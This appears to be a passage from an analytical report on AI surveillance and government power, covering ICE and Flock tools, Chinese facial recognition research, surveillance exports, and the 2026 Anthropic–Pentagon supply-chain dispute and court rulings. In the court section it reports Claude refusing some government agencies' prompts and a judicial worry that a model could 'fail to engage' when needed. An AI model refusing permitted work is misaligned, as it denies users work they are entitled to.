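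In August 2026 Flock cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven. It also announced that police would have to enter a case code for each search and use a tool that flags unusual behaviour. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) quotes a lawyer who called the changes "window dressing" because police officers, not judges, would still decide whom to search for.

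About 300 state and local governments cancelled or declined to renew Flock contracts in 2026, and in December the company announced it was laying off 28% of its staff. Flock makes about 80% of the plate readers on the volunteers' map, but its large share did not stop customers from leaving. Surveillance may not fall for long, because these governments can buy similar cameras from other companies.

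### ICE's data and AI tools

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) combines government records, data from brokers and AI from several companies. One of its main tools is ELITE, which it bought from the US software company Palantir and has used since June 2025. Language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers review the resulting leads. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, decided in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* that this use of AI was not "high-impact" because it only supplies addresses.

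ELITE as a whole also maps potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain may live. Tech Policy Press reports that some of the data comes from the federal health department. The ACLU argues that the official description significantly understates what ELITE can do. DHS may be right that the language models have a narrow job, but that alone is not enough to judge how powerful they make the system when it combines their results with other data.

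ICE let new employees see restricted information in ELITE before they had passed background checks, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026). The government had also not published a legally required privacy assessment.

Since May 2025, ICE agents have used another app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people in the street from their faces or fingerprints. It draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), though the same person may appear many times. Agents have used the app on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, and 404 Media has documented a misidentification. *Mobile Fortify*, an entry in DHS's 2025 inventory, lists the impact assessment, monitoring plan and appeals process as unfinished.

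ICE investigators have also collected voter records in bulk. By late May 2026 HSI had about 50.6 million from the Justice Department and another 48.4 million from other sources, though the two sets may overlap. Palantir says voter data has never been part of ELITE. HSI reported more than 2,000 leads from its election work in 2025 and presented 68 cases for prosecution. The records ICE released do not show which cases, if any, came from analysing the voter data.

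In August 2026 ICE asked companies about a system that would combine much of this work. Investigators would use ordinary language to search billions of call, location, financial and social media records, and generative AI would produce maps, timelines and diagrams of relationships. Biometric Update's *ICE seeks AI platform to analyze billions of investigative records* reports that the system would also handle live wiretaps and data from seized phones. ICE described it as a tool for criminal investigations and said it would log every use of the AI. The request was market research and did not commit ICE to buying anything.

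ICE already has 12 AI applications in use and a general AI platform that runs on Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. It therefore relies on some of the companies that own the most compute, but having three suppliers makes it less dependent on any one of them.

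## Whether AI surveillance helps rulers stay in power

Rulers have always needed many people to help them control a population. These people watch, inform, arrest, prosecute and guard, and any of them can refuse. The political scientist Gene Sharp argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that a ruler's power collapses if enough people stop cooperating. AI could protect a ruler from this by reducing the number of people who have to cooperate, or by making it harder for them to refuse.

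East Germany shows how many people surveillance used to take. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informants in a country of about 16 million, or roughly one employee or informant for every 60 people. They could not save the government. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces, outnumbered and without clear orders from Berlin, let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

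### Which jobs AI can take over

AI can now do much of the watching and reading, but hardly any of the work that involves physical force.

| Task | What current AI can do | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Watching streets | Recognise faces and number plates, detect crowds | Responding to alerts |
| Censoring posts | Delete most banned material within seconds | Judging satire, coded language and new topics |
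| Spying on a closed group | Read its messages, if the police can get them | Informing on what members say in person |
| Arresting a suspect | Identify and locate the person | Making the arrest |
| Prosecuting | Draft documents, recommend a sentence | Approving the charge and the judgement |
| Stopping a large protest | Warn that a crowd is forming | Using force, or threatening to |

Better cameras might have helped the commanders in Leipzig while the marches were still small enough for the police to visit every marcher at home, but they would not have helped weeks later, once 70,000 people were on the street.

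*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese police traced people who had joined the 2022 "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns, even those who had covered their faces. Police used technology for much of the tracing, but officers still had to go to protesters' homes to warn them not to do it again. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, published the report with funding from the Human Rights Foundation.

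### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the best causal evidence in *AI-tocracy*. They collected 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news articles. The events were protests, political demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other public security agencies had awarded to makers of facial recognition AI.

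They first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition. They compared each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, with itself over time, and adjusted for changes that affected the whole country at once. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.7 contracts (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture per quarter.

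Something else could have caused both increases. A booming city might have more protests and also more money for cameras. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can affect whether people turn out but does not depend on what the police plan to buy. An algorithm picked the combinations of weather conditions that best predicted unrest in a prefecture, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Using only the unrest that these conditions predicted, they estimated a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The estimate depends partly on how the algorithm randomly divides the data. Across 100 divisions, the median was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

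Testing whether the purchases reduce later unrest is harder, because the places with the most unrest buy the most AI. Beraja and colleagues got around this by asking how prefectures with different amounts of police AI reacted to weather that usually brings unrest. Their main estimate is roughly

unrest = 0.92W − 0.23WA + other factors

where W is how favourable the weather is to unrest and A is how much facial recognition AI the police had already bought. All three are in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI (A = 0), an increase of one in W adds 0.92 standard deviations of unrest, or about 17 events. If the police have one standard deviation more AI (A = 1), it adds only 0.69, or about 13 events. The AI therefore cuts the effect of the weather by a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by more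 than half, while cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools did not have this effect, so it is unlikely that prefectures that embrace technology are simply calmer. The result for police AI alone is only moderately strong statistically, passing the usual 5% threshold in two of the four main versions of the analysis and only a looser 10% threshold in the other two. The result for AI and cameras combined passes the 5% threshold in all four.

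The main weakness is that the AI purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. A police force that bought AI may have become harsher or better organised at the same time. Beraja and colleagues found that past unrest, local leaders' career incentives and police hiring did not explain the result, but they could not check every other possible explanation.

They also found direct evidence that AI replaces some of the people rulers depend on. A year after buying AI, local police forces were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols.

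Police contracts gave the state better tools for control and also benefited the companies that supplied them. Firms whose first police contract followed a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and about half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract in similar conditions came from another kind of agency. Police contracts can give a firm access to government data, such as video from street cameras, which it can use to improve products for other buyers.

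Beraja and colleagues measured local unrest, which is far less serious than the fall of a government, and they do not conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data also predate the language models that Chinese agencies have since adopted.

### Language models in censorship, policing and courts

Ryan and colleagues describe what has happened since, using procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and state media. They warn that Chinese officials and their suppliers have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do.

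The change is clearest in censorship, much of which AI now carries out. China makes online platforms responsible for what their users post, so every platform needs a way to censor. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance built AI censorship tools for their own platforms and now sell them to smaller companies. China applies similar controls to chatbots before their public release. A 2025 national standard requires developers to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable", and to test their models with questions covering 31 categories of risk.

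Censorship in China still takes a lot of people. More than 3,000 recruitment companies were finding or supplying staff for it in 2025. ASPI's review of over 100 job advertisements found employers asking for "political acumen" and a good sense of current events, because software handles satire, coded speech and newly sensitive topics poorly. It also handles Uyghur and Tibetan poorly. Companies have little commercial reason to build good models for such small languages, so the state is funding models to monitor communication in them. Even so, an employee who would rather leave a post up has less influence if software has already deleted it.

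Language models seem to have changed policing less so far. Shanghai's Pudong district has a "City Brain" that combines information from many sources and had access to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. One town in Pudong ordered a system that raises an alarm when a crowd gathers. Many police forces announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek's models to systems like these, for instance to analyse suspects' movements. Ryan and colleagues judge that such uses are still at an early stage, and that the models are probably most useful for handling large amounts of data quickly.

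Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, a conviction rate of 99.7%, so AI can hardly make convictions more likely, but it can make them faster. Anhui province says its system has cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing certain cases by 50% to 70%.

AI can also make it harder for officials to be lenient. In Shanghai, a model reviews the evidence and recommends whether to prosecute. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case against its advice has to explain why and submit an approval form to a superior. In Xinjiang, the police were ordered to follow a surveillance system without question, although early versions had wrongly classified some people as high risk. Officials have often softened a regime's orders by quietly failing to carry them out. This is riskier for them if software records every departure from its recommendations.

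Ryan goes further in an IPS interview, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), whose title makes a claim about what people come to believe. That is much harder to establish than what censors delete. ASPI's research documents the tools and how agencies say they use them. *AI-tocracy* measured whether places that adopted facial recognition had less unrest afterwards, but nobody has yet done the same for language models.

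### Whether foreign buyers become more repressive

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) counted 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Strong democracies, which are richer, bought more overall than other countries. The two groups also differed in which countries they bought from.

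| Average deals per country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

To check whether China simply trades more with autocracies and weak democracies in general, Beraja and colleagues compared its exports of surveillance AI with its exports of other advanced technology. Only the surveillance AI exports were tilted towards those governments. American exports of surveillance AI had no such tilt.

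These governments also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest, and their elections tended to become less free and fair around the same time. The surveillance AI may not have caused the decline, since a ruler who has decided to crack down might buy it and harass the opposition in the same year.

Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closer to showing cause and effect. They studied 153 projects by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated how much digital repression each recipient country would have had without Huawei's technology, using data from countries that hadn't received it. Online surveillance, internet shutdowns, website filtering and punishment for online posts were all higher than estimated in autocracies, but none was higher in democracies.

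The autocracies in the study were therefore repressive already and became more so. But once Carter and Carter accounted for other differences, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei's technology. Large populations, low incomes and earlier Chinese aid mattered more.

Communications projects made up 90% of the value of these transfers, and much of the equipment was not AI. The study is therefore better evidence about digital repression in general than about AI. Its estimates may also be too low. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* points out that many Huawei contracts are confidential. Some countries that seem to have received nothing therefore probably did receive equipment.

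Some governments have struggled to use surveillance technology they bought, and a supplier can help with that too. Carter and Carter describe how Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician, and asked Huawei engineers to help them operate it. Huawei has denied such involvement. If the account is right, foreign staff did work that the government lacked the skilled people to do.

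The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA, 2020) found that more Chinese finance for communications had not made the African countries receiving it more authoritarian. This finding is compatible with Carter and Carter's results, because a government can punish more people for what they post without changing how it holds elections or treats its courts.

African governments have kept buying surveillance technology. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports that an Institute of Development Studies study of 11 countries found that Nigeria had spent the most, over $470 million, and that large loans came on condition that the borrower bought Chinese technology. A government may therefore choose a Chinese system because China will finance it. Nyabiage explains in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* that governments say they want the cameras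 to fight crime and terrorism, while critics fear they will use them against political opponents and peaceful protesters. The same cameras can be used for both, so we can tell little about a ruler's intentions from a purchase alone.

### Why surveillance may not save a ruler

Government databases are often badly connected. According to Ryan and colleagues, combining data from different departments and places, and acting on it in time, may be harder than collecting it. The problem is partly technical, and AI may reduce it. But Sheena Greitens argued in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that autocrats who fear a coup tend to divide their security forces deliberately, so that no single agency can overthrow them. An agency that could search everyone's records would also know a lot about the ruler's allies.

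Officials may falsify the data. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials falsely reported enormous harvests because that was what their superiors wanted to hear, and the state took grain from people who were starving. A model that learns from false reports will repeat them. Cameras and phone records make some lies harder, since they can give the central government information without going through local officials. But local officials still decide where many of the cameras go and which incidents to record.

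Fear also hides what people think. The economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Suppose that 60% of a population opposes the government but only 5% dares to say so. A system that reads every message perfectly will find only that 5%. Better surveillance could make the ruler's estimate of opposition worse, because more people will keep quiet. The ruler may then miss the discontent until some event shows people how many others share it.

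A ruler can stay in power without knowing what people think, as long as people cannot organise. Surveillance did not prevent the White Paper protests, which broke out in many cities in China, perhaps the most heavily watched country in the world. Within weeks, the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions under pressure from the protests, the spread of the virus and the economic cost. But surveillance helped the police find participants afterwards, and the movement did not grow into a challenge to the Communist Party's rule.

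Street cameras protect rulers less from their own colleagues than from the public. In a discussion of sub-Saharan Africa, Carter and Carter report that coups and assassinations accounted for 70% of autocrats' exits between 1960 and 1989, but only 25% between 1990 and 2021, when elections, term limits, revolts and other popular pressure accounted for 68%. Tools for controlling crowds have therefore become more useful to autocrats, but a general planning a coup may have access to them too.

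Many autocracies have lasted for decades without AI. The Soviet Union survived for almost 70 years, and China's Communist Party had been in power for more than 60 before its police began buying facial recognition on a large scale. The survival of a government that uses AI is therefore weak evidence that AI keeps it in power. *AI-tocracy* avoids this problem by comparing places under the same national government. It supports the narrower claim that facial recognition helps an established autocracy contain local unrest. The claim that this prolongs a regime's rule is still an inference, though a reasonable one for regimes whose main threat is mass protest.

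### How far the evidence applies to democracies

The argument that AI surveillance helps rulers stay in power in democracies is mostly inferred from autocracies. Carter and Carter found no increase in digital repression after democracies received Huawei's technology, which they attribute to courts, legislatures, the press and civil society. In Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient, the president set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other government bodies. Prosecutors raided his offices over this in 2020, and he later disbanded the unit.

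An average can hide exceptions such as India, which Stanford CDDRL cites as a democracy that represses people digitally. India is among the world's most frequent users of internet shutdowns. Weak democracies are harder to judge because Beraja and colleagues' trade study groups them with autocracies. It does not establish whether elected governments that buy surveillance AI in years of unrest later hold less fair elections. Both export studies cover only the period before governments began to use language models widely.

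Preventing protests would not be enough to keep an elected leader in power. Surveillance would also have to weaken the opposition before an election, perhaps by frightening donors, journalists or organisers, or help the leader ignore the result. US unions have evidence that government monitoring makes some members say less online. That could help weaken the opposition, but it is a long way from keeping a party in office.

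## Who decides how a government may use a private company's AI

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, which can attach conditions to the sale. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought in two courts over what happens when the government rejects such conditions. That year the government also gained influence over when developers release new models. Both developments are relevant to the fifth premise of the near-term argument, that governments and firms can combine or commandeer each other's capacities.

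### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's relationship with the company as good at first. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

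In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's competitors.

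Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Pentagon different reasons for refusing to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons and in surveillance. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models would weaken his objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen his objection to surveillance.

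Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the military little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who should decide. But the two sides may also have meant different things by mass surveillance, since Amodei was worried about data that the government can buy legally.

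Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the government exclude it from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the government would have no reason to force a company to supply a product it considered too dangerous to use.

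Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer, because Amazon and Google, which supply most of its compute, also sell to the military.

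Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides never signed it. But in April Anthropic began giving government agencies access to a new model, Mythos, for cyber defence, and the National Security Agency and NASA had started to use it, according to news reports.

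### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI later published parts of the contract. The contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. After public criticism, the two sides added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

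The Pentagon was therefore willing to put some limits in writing, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic became a security threat just by asking for them. But the limits differed. OpenAI's weapons clause relied on rules the government had already made for itself, whereas Anthropic's would have applied regardless of those rules.

The companies also differed in how they could enforce their terms. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, where it runs its own safeguards. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Anthropic had less technical control. Its restrictions were contractual, and it could not check whether the military followed them because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

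### Why two courts ruled differently

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which define the term in similar but not identical words. Challenges to a designation under one of the laws must go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued there and in California on the same day in March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
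|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a product | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Possible effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" its use | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" its use |
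| Court | Northern District of California (Judge Rita Lin) | D.C. Circuit (three judges) |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The Pentagon won 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude or switch it off in the middle of an operation. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access or change a model once it is on a military network. The government argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin noted in the order that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new Claude model before using it.

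The designation also broke the Pentagon's own rules. The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the Pentagon's records contain no discussion of such measures. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it himself while negotiating the contract.

Besides ruling on the statute, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning military contractors from all business with the company. Under Lin's ruling,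 the Pentagon can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under section 4713. Their reasoning depends on the word "manipulate". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, and this training can create a supply-chain risk even if Anthropic means well, because a refusal can deny the user a function.

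myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Katsas and Rao also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because its terms "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility in a way that "any person" and "manipulate" do not.

Their practical worry was that Anthropic might train a future Claude to enforce its contract terms. A defence system that relied on Claude might then "fail to engage" when the military needed it, in words quoted by MeriTalk. They cited times when Claude had refused requests from government users, and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation.

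Lin's account of these incidents is less alarming. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but the government identified no attempt to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

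The two courts' descriptions of the technology are compatible, because Anthropic cannot change a Claude model already on a military network but decides how to train the next one. The danger therefore depends on whether the Pentagon's tests would catch an unwanted refusal in time. NPR reports that government lawyers called AI models too large and opaque to evaluate like ordinary hardware. That may be true, but the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

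Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. Courts often interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. A shop's ban on "dogs, cats and other animals", for example, does not cover its customers. "Or otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious interference, so Henderson would limit the phrase to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's own statements about the law also point to a narrower meaning.

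Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces restrictions the Pentagon dislikes must give them up or risk being called a national security threat. National Law Review adds that a software company that can cut off nonpaying customers could "deny" the government a service, and one that can send out updates could "manipulate" its product. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would count as a risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

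Section 4713 also requires that the exclusion be necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures not be reasonably available. But the majority accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" with Anthropic to avoid the delay and expense of checking Claude's uses one system at a time. Most large buyers could make the same argument about most suppliers, so the second condition may not protect contractors much.

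The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which the wording of the statutes cannot explain. The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published essays calling for limits on AI. It acted when Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin took the continued negotiations as a sign that the Pentagon did not believe its own warnings about sabotage.

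Both inferences could be correct, because the Pentagon may have acted over a contract term and exaggerated the danger to justify it. The majority's account explains well why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but less well why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. However, that order was at issue only in California.

### What remains in force

The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government or from contractors' work for other customers, although National Law Review warns that some contractors may find it easier to drop Anthropic's products altogether.

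Anthropic told the California court that reinstating all the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In April, while the United States was at war with Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military purchasing during a conflict. In September the majority noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. A smaller supplier might have gone out of business before getting a ruling.

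Both cases may still be open. The government appealed in April against a preliminary order from Lin, as AP (2026) reported, and was expected to appeal against her August ruling too, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case there, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

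Full appeals courts seldom agree to rehear cases decided by their panels. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear Anthropic’s case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Control over the release of new models

Before it buys any AI, a government can also influence when a model reaches the public. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

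Two events support Lawfare's view. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can obtain, but they can also affect American customers if a developer cannot reliably separate foreign users from American ones.

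A request is voluntary if a company can refuse it without suffering for it, and after June any developer had reason to doubt that it could. Still, one forced withdrawal and one request are weak evidence of a system, and they do not show that the government would block a model just because its developer had declined an early review. Under a true licensing law, releasing a model without permission would itself be illegal.

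An informal system may give officials more freedom than a licensing law would. Such a law would normally specify which models need approval and the grounds for refusal, and a developer could challenge a refusal in court. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reported that officials were withholding details of the voluntary framework. Anthropic could sue over its designation because Hegseth had signed an order, but a developer that delays a model after a phone call from an official has much less to challenge in court.

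One good reason for early access is that government specialists may find a dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, while there is still time to fix the problem. Their tests need not delay a release if they run alongside the developer's own.

But a delay could matter a great deal to competition. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, so holding a closed model back for one month could use up a quarter of its lead over them. A government could influence which companies stay ahead by delaying models from its critics but not from its allies. The Commerce Department acted less than four months after Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. That timing alone is weak evidence of a motive, though it may raise suspicion. Publishing the criteria would be the best way to remove that suspicion.

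Relations with the companies have since become more cooperative. On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, President Trump and AI companies signed their voluntary agreement on self-regulation, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the exact standards.

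The accord is some evidence against the licensing view, because it relies on companies to check themselves and does not require the government to approve each model. But it also lets the White House and six of the industry's most powerful companies set rules between themselves. Smaller developers, customers and Congress have less say in such an agreement than they would in a law.

### The case for and against a supplier's veto

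The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, bases its case on the fact that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. It argues that a company can criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

The Pentagon also has a practical objection. Michael said Anthropic proposed at a December 2025 meeting that the military call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Officers tracking an incoming missile may have no time for such a call. If a military system combined products from ten suppliers, each with its own restrictions, its operators would have to follow all ten sets.

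This is a convincing argument for choosing another supplier. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, which suggests that the company had no real veto. The argument is a much weaker case for cutting Anthropic off from its private customers. It is also not enough to justify forcing the company to supply a model for uses it believes are unsafe, because an elected government can defend the country without having every company's help on its own terms.

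Elections are also a weaker check on surveillance than on many other decisions. People cannot vote against a secret programme, and the government may use it against the politicians and journalists who would oppose it. If the law allows officials to buy and analyse records about millions of people, a promise to act lawfully does little to limit such surveillance. A supplier's refusal may then be the only obstacle until a court or legislature acts.

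A company's refusal would be an unreliable check on how a government uses AI. The company can change its terms when it gets a new chief executive or needs the money, and the public has no say in that. Companies with worse motives can also refuse. If an AI developer would not let tax inspectors use its model to investigate technology firms, many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would object, although both companies would be limiting what an elected government could lawfully do. Supporters of the Pentagon have a similar problem, because the next president they distrust could use the D.C. Circuit's ruling against a supplier they admire.

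A further problem is that a supplier may not know what its customer is doing. Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200, the Israeli military unit that stored Palestinians' phone calls on the company's cloud. An earlier review, which Microsoft announced in May 2025, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After *The Guardian* published its story in August, the company ordered a second review, which examined Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's files, and found support for parts of the story.

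Microsoft could switch the services off because it ran the servers, but it acted only after journalists told it where to look. Anthropic would depend even more on leaks because it cannot see what the military does with Claude, though leaks from classified networks are rare and risky.

The argument from democratic accountability is weaker in this case. Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza cannot vote in Israeli elections, so they could not vote out the government recording their calls. They had no vote at Microsoft either, but its terms happened to forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and its employees had campaigned on their behalf. The protection was limited because the unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

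### What happens if every supplier agrees, or only one exists

A company's refusal stops a government only if every other capable supplier refuses too. Suppose five companies could do the job and each has a 50% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With only one capable supplier, the chance of refusal would be 50%.

In reality, companies watch each other. A public scandal might lead several to refuse at once. But if the government punishes the first company to refuse, the others may be more willing to agree. If the punishment cut the chance of refusal to 10% for each of the remaining four, the chance of all four refusing would be 1 in 10,000. The designation of Anthropic could therefore affect the government's relations with its other suppliers even if the full D.C. Circuit overturns it.

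Hegseth's January order is meant to get the same terms from every company that sells AI to the Pentagon. If they all accept, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies will limit military AI. The public would also lose a source of information, because there may be no dispute to report when a supplier quietly accepts "all lawful uses". The argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon made the disputed uses front-page news, and OpenAI tightened its contract after people criticised it.

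Open-weight models make refusals even less effective, because an agency with its own chips can run one without asking the developer. Surveillance that involves reading large numbers of messages does not require the best model, so it would hardly matter if open-weight models were a few months behind. A refusal by a leading developer probably matters more for work that needs the most capable models, such as advanced cyber operations.

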